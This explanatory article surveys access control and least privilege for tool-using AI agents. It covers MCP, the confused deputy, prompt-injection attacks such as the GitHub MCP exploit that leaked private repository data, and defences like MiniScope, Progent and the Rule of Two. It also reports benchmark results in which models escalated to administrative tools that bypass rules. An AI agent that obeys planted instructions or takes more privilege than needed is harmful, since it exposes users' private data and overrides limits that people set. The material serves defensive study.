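# Access control and least privilege for AI agents that combine tools and data at run time

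## What access control is and what changes when an AI agent makes the requests

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or use which resources. Operating systems apply it to files, databases to tables, and online services to user accounts. For most of its history, the programs making requests were ordinary software, and developers had written down their possible requests before they ran. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model in a loop that chooses and issues tool calls to pursue a goal. A tool call is a structured request from the model that makes external software read, write, send or run something.

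*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a small office task that illustrates most of the difficulties. An assistant has to prepare a report from approved records, send the draft to a reviewer, and deliver the reviewed report to one recipient, Alice. The user types only a sentence or two. The assistant decides which records to open, whether to process them on the office's own machine or through a hosted service (which would then receive a copy), what to pass to the reviewer, and when the report is ready to send.

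### Subjects, objects and rights

Most access control still rests on a picture from the early 1970s. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a computer system as a set of objects, a set of domains and a matrix. Objects are the things that need protection, such as files and running processes. Domains, which later writers usually call subjects, are the entities that have access to objects. Each cell of the matrix holds the rights one subject has over one object, as words like "read" or "write". A request is then a triple of subject *s*, object *o* and right *r*, and the system permits it exactly when *r* appears in the cell A[*s*, *o*]. For the office task, a fragment of the matrix might look like this:

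| | Approved records | Draft report | Mail service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | read, write | send |
| Reviewer | | read | |
| Records clerk | read, write | | send |

The assistant can read the records but cannot alter them, and the reviewer cannot open them. Alice does not appear in the table because the last column covers the whole mail service, so "send" permits a message to anybody. Lampson treated the choice of objects as a matter of convention, so an administrator could split the column into "mail to Alice" and "mail to Bob", but somebody has to think of that distinction beforehand.

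Most cells of an access matrix are empty in practice, so systems store it in pieces. An access control list stores one column with the object. A capability stores a single cell, which the subject holds in a form it cannot forge.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing such mechanisms, and two of them recur in nearly every paper on agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it can't safely rely on an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the authority since then. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It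 also reduces interactions among privileged programs, so auditors have fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Under a third principle, fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless somebody has granted permission, so a blank cell in the table means no access.

Applying least privilege requires knowing which privileges a job needs. For a payroll program, a developer can find this out by reading the code.

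### What later models added, and what they took for granted

Large organisations could not fill in a matrix cell by cell. Role-based access control puts a job function between people and permissions. For example, an administrator attaches permissions to the role of records clerk and then assigns people to it. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) trace the history of these models to find where agents break them. They find that role-based access control tacitly assumes that code running under a role will behave as the role requires.

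Attribute-based control replaces the fixed role with a rule based on attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment. For example, a rule might let a clerk open her own department's records during office hours. Such a rule works when the attributes are current and the system can evaluate each request without considering what the same program did earlier or will do next.

Usage control, which Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu developed in the early 2000s, treats authorization as lasting for as long as the use does. It adds obligations, such as a manager's prior approval, attributes that change with use, such as a remaining budget, and checks that continue after access begins. Wei and Xiong regard it as the closest predecessor of what agents need. However, it assumes that the subject does not choose its own operations, and it makes no provision for effects inside other people's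 systems.

OAuth is the protocol behind the screen where a user lets an application act on an online account without giving it the password. The application receives a token limited to named scopes, such as reading a calendar or sending mail. This arrangement relies on a person or company having chosen the application and knowing what it is for. A scope as broad as "send mail" does little harm when the application's code only sends invoices.

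### Six terms that come apart

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that request may go ahead. Using these terms loosely rarely matters with ordinary software, but the distinction matters with agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for the specific action it is attempting.

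A permission is a single rule that allows a given operation on a given resource, such as letting an assistant send messages through the mail service. Authority is everything a person or program can access or bring about by using the permissions it holds. For example, an assistant with one permission to read records and another to send mail has the authority to mail the records to a stranger, even though nobody wrote a rule allowing that.

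A grant is the part of the user's authority handed to the agent for a task, along with its conditions. For instance, the agent may read the approved records and, once the reviewer has signed off, send the summary to Alice. A credential is the token or key that a service checks before it carries out a request. Wei and Xiong trace one restriction from grant to credential to check. "Send summary S to Alice" becomes a credential for sending mail, and the credential becomes a check that the token is valid. Each stage verifies something, but the restriction to Alice is already lost in the credential.

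### One step of an agent

A language model works from its context, the text it is given at each step. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls. The model reads this context and emits a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. A call to a mail tool, for example, might give a recipient, a subject line and a body. The host, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, attaches a stored credential and sends the request to the service, so the model itself sends nothing. The service checks the credential and acts on the request. Its reply is added to the context as text, and the loop starts again.

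Surapani and colleagues observe that in this arrangement the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the host that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. That separation brings back an old hazard, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The mail service receives a valid token and a well-formed message, but no information about why the model wrote the message.

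Many developers now connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. A client inside the host manages connections to servers, which are independent programs that offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. When the host connects, the server supplies the names of its tools and descriptions of them in natural language. According to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk assessment of open-source servers, these descriptions enter the model's context before the user has asked for anything. Tool results enter it later, as *AgentBound* (2025) illustrates with an agent that reads local files and fetches web pages.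 Anyone who writes a tool's description or a web page that the agent fetches therefore writes part of what the model reads.

What an MCP server can reach depends largely on where it runs. A local server starts on the user's own machine and "runs with your user account permissions", according to MCP's documentation, quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), so a tool meant for one folder may have access to the whole account. A remote server is a network service and needs the same defences as any other. The first version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the required framework for authorization over the web, and the release of 28 July 2026 tightened authorization again, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

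### How many tools there are

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those months, "action" tools, which change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether anyone called the tools afterwards. Software development accounts for 90% of the server downloads, so an assistant that writes office reports is not yet typical.

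MCP has grown steeply since then. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in the month of the protocol's first anniversary. ChatGPT users also generated 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol.

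Counts of MCP servers vary with the method used. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a page on a commercial tracking site, showed 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, but fewer than a third of them name a package whose downloads the site could measure. Zhou and colleagues probed the internet for remote servers and found 7,973 that responded. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the figure probably overstates the problem. One, however, let any caller retrieve more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, with names, phone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers using OAuth authentication that they could test.

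### Requests written from text that strangers can influence

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent will read, so that the model acts on them as though they came from the user. Suppose one of the approved records contains the line "also copy Bob". A conventional reporting program treats the line as a string of characters to print or skip. The assistant receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request and may include Bob's address in its next tool call.

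Wei and Xiong grade attackers by what they control, from a compromised model at the top to content alone at the bottom, and an attacker at the bottom grade can carry out this attack. They also cite recent work arguing that agents may always fall for some injections, and they conclude that the defence belongs in the authorization layer, where it does not depend on the model recognising an injection. Their paper specifies such a layer and proves properties of it under stated assumptions, but they have not yet measured one in operation.

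They argue that the older models struggle because access control has relied for sixty years on the set of protected requests being "fixed by code the principal trusts". The principal is the person or organisation whose authority is at stake. Zhou and Zhang draw the same contrast in engineering terms. In a conventional distributed system, the code fixes which component calls which, and the logic that steers the system is kept separate from untrusted data. An agent assembles that logic as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with observations.

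As history this is a little too neat. Lampson's 1971 paper already considers a program calling another program that it distrusts, and Saltzer and Schroeder have a word, confinement, for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. The classical authors did not assume that programs were honest. What the everyday practice of setting permissions did assume is more modest: that somebody could learn in advance what a program would need, and that the program would not pick up a new purpose from its input. An agent can violate both conditions in one afternoon. (Human employees improvise too, of course, but they do not usually take orders from a line in a spreadsheet.)

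In the office task, nobody can list the assistant's calls before it starts. It may discover that a record refers to an annex, or use the hosted service because the tables are too long to handle locally. If the mail server doesn't confirm delivery, it may send the summary twice. Zhou and Zhang mark four points at which the task needs a separate decision, and permission at one does not establish permission at the next. These points are reading the records, sharing the draft with the reviewer, disclosing inputs to a hosted service, and releasing the result to the recipient.

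The matrix allows both a message to Alice and a message to Bob, because "send" is in the assistant's cell and the token is valid. Splitting the mail column by recipient would stop the message to Bob, but it would not settle whether the assistant should have access to the hosted service, because that depends on a plan the assistant has not yet chosen.

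## Least privilege when the plan is made during the task

Applying least privilege to an agent requires first deciding whether its job is the role an organisation has given it, the task a user has set, or the plan it has chosen for that task. Each calls for a different amount of authority.

### Role, task and plan

Most organisations already know how to administer least privilege for a role. Microsoft (2026) warns companies deploying agents that an agent without a managed identity and a least-privilege role may read or change sensitive data nobody intended it to touch. But a role has to cover every task that might come up. The office assistant's role would include permission to read records, use the hosted service and send mail, and the assistant would have all these permissions even when someone asked only for a word count.

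*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes treating the role as an upper limit on permissions. A classifier reads the task and selects permissions within that limit, while company policy rules out certain combinations. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not hold, however it reasons. Noyan has so far published a dataset but no test of the design. The dataset contains 600 synthetic office prompts, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needs from a list of 15. The labels initially exceeded the role limits in 46 cases, which Noyan reduced to 3 by revising the policy and the dataset together.

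Least privilege for a task is narrower than permission to use a tool. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts permission to use a bank's transfer operation with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. The office task likewise needs permission only to send one summary to Alice, not to send mail in general. Surapani and colleagues list the levels at which such limits have to apply: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and whatever a sub-agent receives. The restriction to Alice applies to an argument, so hiding or showing the mail tool cannot enforce it.

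A task can still allow several plans. Zhou and Zhang compare two for the office report. One processes the approved records locally, while the other gathers more data and uploads it to a hosted service for analysis. An auditor who checks the hosted plan may find every permission necessary, because removing any one of them would break the plan. But if either plan would produce an accurate and complete enough report, the hosted plan's permissions are excessive, because the local plan discloses less.

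Zhou and Zhang therefore move least privilege back to the moment when the agent chooses a plan. Let *g* be the goal and Π_q(*g*) the set of candidate plans that reach it with at least quality *q*. Let A(π) be the authority that plan π needs, and G the authority available under the current grant. The planner should look for

π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

The plan must be good enough, and the grant G must already cover everything it needs. If G covers the approved records, the draft, the reviewer and the message to Alice, the local plan passes. The hosted plan fails because G doesn't cover its wider dataset or its disclosure to the service. If G covers both plans, both pass, and the planner has to compare how much access, disclosure, cost and user effort each involves. If no plan passes, the system can propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user what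 they meant.

Whoever sets the quality threshold *q* also sets the agent's privilege. If *q* requires an analysis that only the hosted service can perform, the local plan is no longer in Π_q(*g*), and the extra disclosure becomes necessary by definition.

There may also be no single plan that needs the least privilege. One plan might need sensitive local files while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and neither set of permissions contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in real catalogues of permissions. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the adequate plans with their tradeoffs. This seems right, though it leaves the decision to a person or a policy.

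### How much authority sits unused

Excess authority was normal before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts that build and test code) had more privilege than they needed. It also cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used 1% of their permissions. Developers could have read the workflow scripts to find out what permissions the scripts needed, so the difficulty of predicting what an agent will do explains none of this excess. Broad permissions are convenient, and unused ones rarely cause trouble.

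Unused permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server with a classic personal access token, a password-like credential that carries the broad "repo" scope. The token lets the assistant use roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, on every repository the user can access, but summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two read-only tools. In an attack reported in May 2025, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

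A token restricted to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. People who have to issue a new token for each task will be tempted to issue one that covers everything.

### Which tool an agent reaches for

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents use more authority than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six can complete the task alone, so an agent never needs the higher-privilege tools. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being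 down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The agent has five turns.

Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged when the agent calls a higher-privilege tool without having tried a lower-privilege one that would suffice. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns an error stating that the service is briefly unreachable and the call should be retried. Instead of retrying, a small model, Qwen3-4B, calls an administrative tool that bypasses the enrolment rules, and reports success.

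Six of the eleven models tested made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Much of the problem arises when ordinary tools fail. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

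General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at over-privileged choices worked better. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalised early use of stronger ones, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

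The benchmark's main measure leaves out some unnecessary escalation. It does not count cases where an agent tries all three ordinary tools once and then calls an administrative one, even though a retry would have succeeded. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and counted escalation both before and after the agent had tried every ordinary tool. Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in only 7.9%, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped to report the failures, which is safe but of little help to a user who needs the task done.

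### Deriving permissions from a proposed plan

Agents can't be relied on to pick the weaker tool, so several systems limit what they can pick from. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) places a checking program between the agent and the user's online services. MiniScope starts from the OAuth scopes each service publishes and the operations each scope permits. If scope *s*₂ permits everything *s*₁ permits, MiniScope places *s*₁ below *s*₂ in a hierarchy.

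When a user makes a request, the agent submits its plan as a graph of tool calls. MiniScope then looks for the set of scopes that covers every call and minimises the sum of cost(*v*)·*x_v* over all scopes *v*. Here, cost(*v*) is the number of operations the scope permits, and *x_v* is 1 if the scope is selected and 0 otherwise. Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always minimise this sum, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route.

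The user then decides whether to allow any new scopes once, for the session, always or not at all. MiniScope gives the agent a session token and holds the real credentials itself. It checks every call against the approved scopes and attaches the user's credential only if the call passes. If the plan changes, it keeps the scopes already granted and calculates the smallest set of scopes to add.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests to ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they asked language models to choose the permissions, proprietary models found the optimal set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The solver defines what counts as optimal, so this comparison shows that the models are unreliable at the calculation but doesn't show that the cost function is a good one. Six real connectors requested more access than they needed, and MiniScope added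 only 1–6% to response times. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate at which users had to confirm permissions ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user.

MiniScope can stop an agent that only has permission to read mail from deleting it. It cannot stop misuse within a scope, so once the user allows sending mail, the agent can send it to Bob as well as Alice. It also takes the plan as given. If the office assistant proposes the hosted service, MiniScope will calculate the least authority needed to use it. *Prudentia*, another system, applies policy while the agent is still forming the plan.

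### Narrowing freely, widening with approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about the arguments of a tool call, so a policy can allow the agent to send messages only to Alice. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. An ordinary program checks each call against the current policy and blocks anything that no rule allows.

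In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email headed "TODOs for the week" requires. The first policy, P₁, permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The language model therefore proposes a second policy, P₂, which adds permission to read mail, look up Slack details and post a message.

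Before P₂ takes effect, Progent checks whether A(P₂) ⊆ A(P₁), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, gives a definite answer. P₂ permits calls that P₁ did not, so it counts as an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permission with another would also count, since a single newly permitted call is enough.

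Next, the agent learns the user's Slack name, and P₃ restricts posting to that name. This change only removes permitted calls, so Progent applies it automatically. One of the emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the drafting model follows it and proposes permission to send email, the solver detects that this would expand the set of permitted calls and holds the change for approval. If the agent tries to send the email anyway, Progent blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent can carry on with the summary. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink.

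On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these runs, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's objections stopped nothing. The reduction came from the narrow policies that the language model wrote and the rule that blocks everything else. The first policy alone, with no updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero, but users who approve too readily would lose that benefit.

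Attack success is also an indirect measure of least privilege, because a policy could permit far more than a task needs and still happen to block the attacks in a benchmark. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria, and they would also count wrongly refused calls and the burden on users. Zhou and Zhang would add a comparison across plans, because testing one fixed plan shows only how well the permissions fit that plan.

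### Putting a price on authority

MiniScope and Progent limit a plan after the agent has proposed it. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which would show the agent the downside of using authority while it is still choosing a plan. Nobody has evaluated the complete scheme. Their worked example comes from a short simulation whose parameters they chose to make its behaviour visible.

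An agent starts with a *baseline*, a small amount of authority. It can borrow more, up to an *envelope* set by its owner. A *ceiling*, set by the organisation's security staff, lists what it may never hold. Following Meta's Rule of Two, the ceiling forbids combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and an external or state-changing channel in one session. The program that issues credentials lends extra authority on *leases*. In the example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Every minute of a lease draws on a *budget* that gradually refills, while the baseline uses none of it. When the budget is empty, the agent falls back to its baseline.

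To calculate the cost, Parkinson and colleagues give reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. They add up the weights of all borrowed permissions and multiply the sum by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination of three properties already present in the session. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property present and 3 with two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

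Their coding assistant can read public issues at baseline, so every session already contains untrusted input. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the prices are:

| Borrowed authority | Properties in the session | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public repository's code | untrusted input | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Read and write that code | untrusted input, external channel | (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 |
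| Read one private repository | untrusted input, sensitive data | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Administrative access with two properties present would use 9 × 3 = 27 units a minute, but the ceiling in the example forbids it.

Suppose the assistant has to repair a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes, which uses 9 units, then borrows write access for another six. The surcharge raises the rate from 12 to about 14 units a minute, so this stage uses 84 units, for a total of 93. Borrowing both permissions at the outset for 20 minutes would have used 240. Holding both for only 12 minutes would have used 144, so most of the saving comes from giving the authority back early.

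In a second scenario, a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant borrows access to one private repository a minute, and the surcharge raises the total rate from 3.5 to 49.3 units by the eighth. Its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling prevents publication by refusing the external channel. The budget only limits how much the assistant can read and for how long, so it offers little protection against a disclosure that takes seconds.

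The ceiling can also block legitimate work. In the office task, the approved records are sensitive, and one of them may contain a stranger's instruction to copy Bob. If the organisation labels them accordingly, reading them gives the session two of the three properties, and sending the summary to Alice would add the third. The issuer would then refuse the message the user asked for. Parkinson and colleagues accept that such cases need an exception approved by the owner, or a trusted step that passes cleaned data to a new session.

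Parkinson and colleagues tested one part of this idea by rerunning ToolPrivBench with a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 added to each tool's description. The largest effect was on Qwen3.5-397B, whose early escalations fell from 38.4% to 19.1% of scenarios. But the model still made most of the escalations it had avoided early on, after trying each ordinary tool once, and the share of tasks it completed without a stronger tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised that share to 51.1%. Irrelevant labels showing response times did not reduce early escalation in any model, so the content of the labels matters. The experiment did not enforce any limits, so it provides no evidence about budgets, leases or ceilings.

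### Looking around before asking

An obvious objection is that an agent often has to explore before anyone knows what access it needs. The office assistant, for example, has to open a record to learn that it refers to an annex. If the first grant is too narrow, the agent may never find the best plan, but a grant wide enough for every plan it might find violates least privilege from the start.

Zhou and Zhang reply that choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. They propose staged authorization, in which the user or organisation first permits limited exploration, the agent uses what it finds to look for a plan within the access granted, and anything further requires a separate request. The Model Context Protocol already recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. For the office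 report, a first stage might let the assistant see the titles of the approved records and the size of their tables, without access to mail or the hosted service. That could be enough to tell whether local processing will do.

The reply works well when reading carries little risk and the danger comes from writing or sending, as with the failing build. It works less well when reading is itself harmful, as it would be with medical files, or when the agent can judge a plan only by trying it. For example, testing whether the hosted service gives better results may require sending it some of the data.

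Progent comes closest to testing this. Only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, which suggests that granting permissions in stages need not overwhelm users with requests. However, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout those runs, which authorized much of the exploration in advance. Many of the benchmark's requests also specify the task clearly. An assistant that has to work out its task as it goes would probably ask for approval more often.

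On this evidence, the objection holds against a fixed set of permissions chosen at the start, but not against least privilege applied in stages. Staging creates another problem, because the agent reads text during exploration that strangers may have written, and that text may influence its next request for authority. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the issuer should explain each request to the owner using facts it holds itself, such as the task and the permissions involved, and ignore the agent's explanation.

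The permission to explore also has to end. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as the agent operates. Expiring credentials partly address the second problem, and AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends them. Once a credential expires, the assistant can't use it to open the records again, but whatever it has read stays in its context until the session ends.

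## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An agent keeps what it has read, so whether its next step is safe depends on its earlier ones. Suppose the office assistant may read the approved records and send tables to the hosted service for formatting. It opens a record, finds a table of staff salaries in an annex, and sends that table to the service. The access matrix allows each step, but together they give an outside company salary data that the office never agreed to share.

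*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls such an outcome a compositional authorization failure. A local check decides whether to allow each action in a run, based only on that action and the current state. The run is a compositional failure if every action passes its check but the sequence violates a global policy, which expresses what the user authorized for the whole episode. Runs that are acceptable alone can also fail in combination, and a monitor that sees only one run cannot reliably detect some of these cases.

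Their Φ has five parts, and a run must satisfy all of them. The agent's actions must stay within the user's task (intent). What it discloses must depend only on information that the purpose covers (purpose). Its outputs must not draw on untrusted or off-limits sources in ways the policy excludes (provenance). Its disclosures must stay within what the user agreed to, individually and in total (consent). The system must recheck delegated authority before anyone uses it (delegation).

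In the salary example, the right agent holds the right token, the software works, and no single action breaks a rule. Most security incidents involve a failure in one of these areas. If a credential is stolen, revoking it ends the problem, and if a software flaw lets a program do something its design excludes, a patch fixes it. In other incidents, a single action breaks a written rule because the check failed or nobody built one.

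A new rule can turn a compositional failure into an ordinary violation. If the office forbids sending annexes to the hosted service, a check on that single call can stop the upload. An administrator can deal with many combinations this way, but only those somebody thought of before the assistant chose its plan.

### Older forms of the problem

Organisations used separation of duty to address this problem long before they had agents. It prevents any one person from completing a sensitive transaction. A company lets a clerk enter invoices and a manager approve them, because someone with both permissions could pay a fictitious supplier. Similarly, in the office task, a reviewer must approve the summary before Alice receives it. If the assistant can start a second agent and appoint it as the reviewer, the review is no longer independent.

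The Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised in 1989, makes a person's permissions depend on what that person has already read. They had in mind consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant can begin with any client, but once she has read one bank's files, she can't read those of rival banks, though she can still read an oil company's.

Brewer and Nash also saw that two consultants could breach the wall together. Suppose one works for Bank A and the oil company, and the other for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies Bank A's secrets into the oil company's files, the second can read them. The policy therefore also bars a consultant who can read one company's confidential data from writing to another company's files.

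Permitted facts can also combine to reveal a forbidden one. A personnel database might hide individual salaries but release totals. A user can then make two permitted queries, one for a department's total payroll and one for the total without its manager, and subtract to find the manager's salary.

### Whether a right can leak

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied whether anyone could test a system for leaks in advance. They started from an access matrix like Lampson's and added commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. For example, a command could let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

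Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every starting matrix and list of commands, whether some sequence of those commands can leak a right *r*, meaning put it into a cell that did not have it. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The cells represent the machine's tape, and the right leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right leaks could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is known to be impossible.

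This result has limited consequences for agents. It rules out a single method that works for all systems, but safety remains decidable for many restricted systems, including those where nobody can create new subjects or objects. A guard that only has to allow or refuse the next call does not need to predict every possible future. The result also concerns how rights move between cells, and no cell changes in the salary example, so a system could pass the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman test and still send the salaries to the hosted service.

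The theorem matters more when agents can start other agents, install tool servers or issue tokens, because the number of subjects then has no fixed limit. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses it to distinguish the rights a subject holds now from those it could acquire through permitted changes. Designers who want guarantees about the rights an agent could acquire have to restrict how rights can change.

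Limiting the length of a run also makes the problem tractable. Pandey and colleagues built AL-Synth, a program that takes a model of an agent's tools and a policy and searches for the shortest run that breaks the policy even though every step passes its own check. On a model with 11 actions, each search took less than a tenth of a second for runs of up to 12 steps. Listing every failure was much harder, because the number of failures grew from 1 at three steps to 29,337 at seven. Someone must first write an accurate model of the tools, and a search limited to 12 steps can't rule out failures in longer runs.

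### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can get text into such an agent's input may be able to use prompt injection to make the agent fetch private data and send it to them.

Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of attack since April 2023. The vendors fixed most of these vulnerabilities quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But no vendor can do this for users who assemble their own tools, which the Model Context Protocol encourages.

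The attack on GitHub's MCP server shows how ordinary each step can look. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the security company demonstrated the attack on repositories it had set up itself, so no outside user lost data. The demonstration account had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent.

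The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could view. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The user's token allowed the agent to read the public issues, read the private repositories and open a pull request. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

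Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. The check compares the repository named in each call with those named earlier, so it depends on the agent's history. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between two of its user's own repositories.

GitHub later limited the untrusted content instead. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a lockdown mode for its MCP server, in which the agent sees issues and comments in public repositories only if their authors are allowed to change the code. This removes an attacker's easiest way in, but it also prevents the agent from sorting the public's bug reports, which a project might well want it to do.

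The same combination appeared in another GitHub product in 2026. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the company Noma Security found a vulnerable configuration of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically in response to events. The agent read public issues when someone assigned them, could read the organisation's private repositories, and could post public comments. Instructions hidden in an issue led it to reveal private information in a comment.

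### The Rule of Two and its price

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's warning into the design rule that Parkinson and colleagues built into their ceiling. It advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of three properties in a session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's route for sending data out because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context should not run autonomously, and its actions should be subject to a person's approval or another reliable check.

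The rule does not depend on recognising an attack. If any one of the properties is missing, an instruction planted in a stranger's text cannot make the agent access private data and send it out. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and users can defeat the approval step by confirming every warning without reading it.

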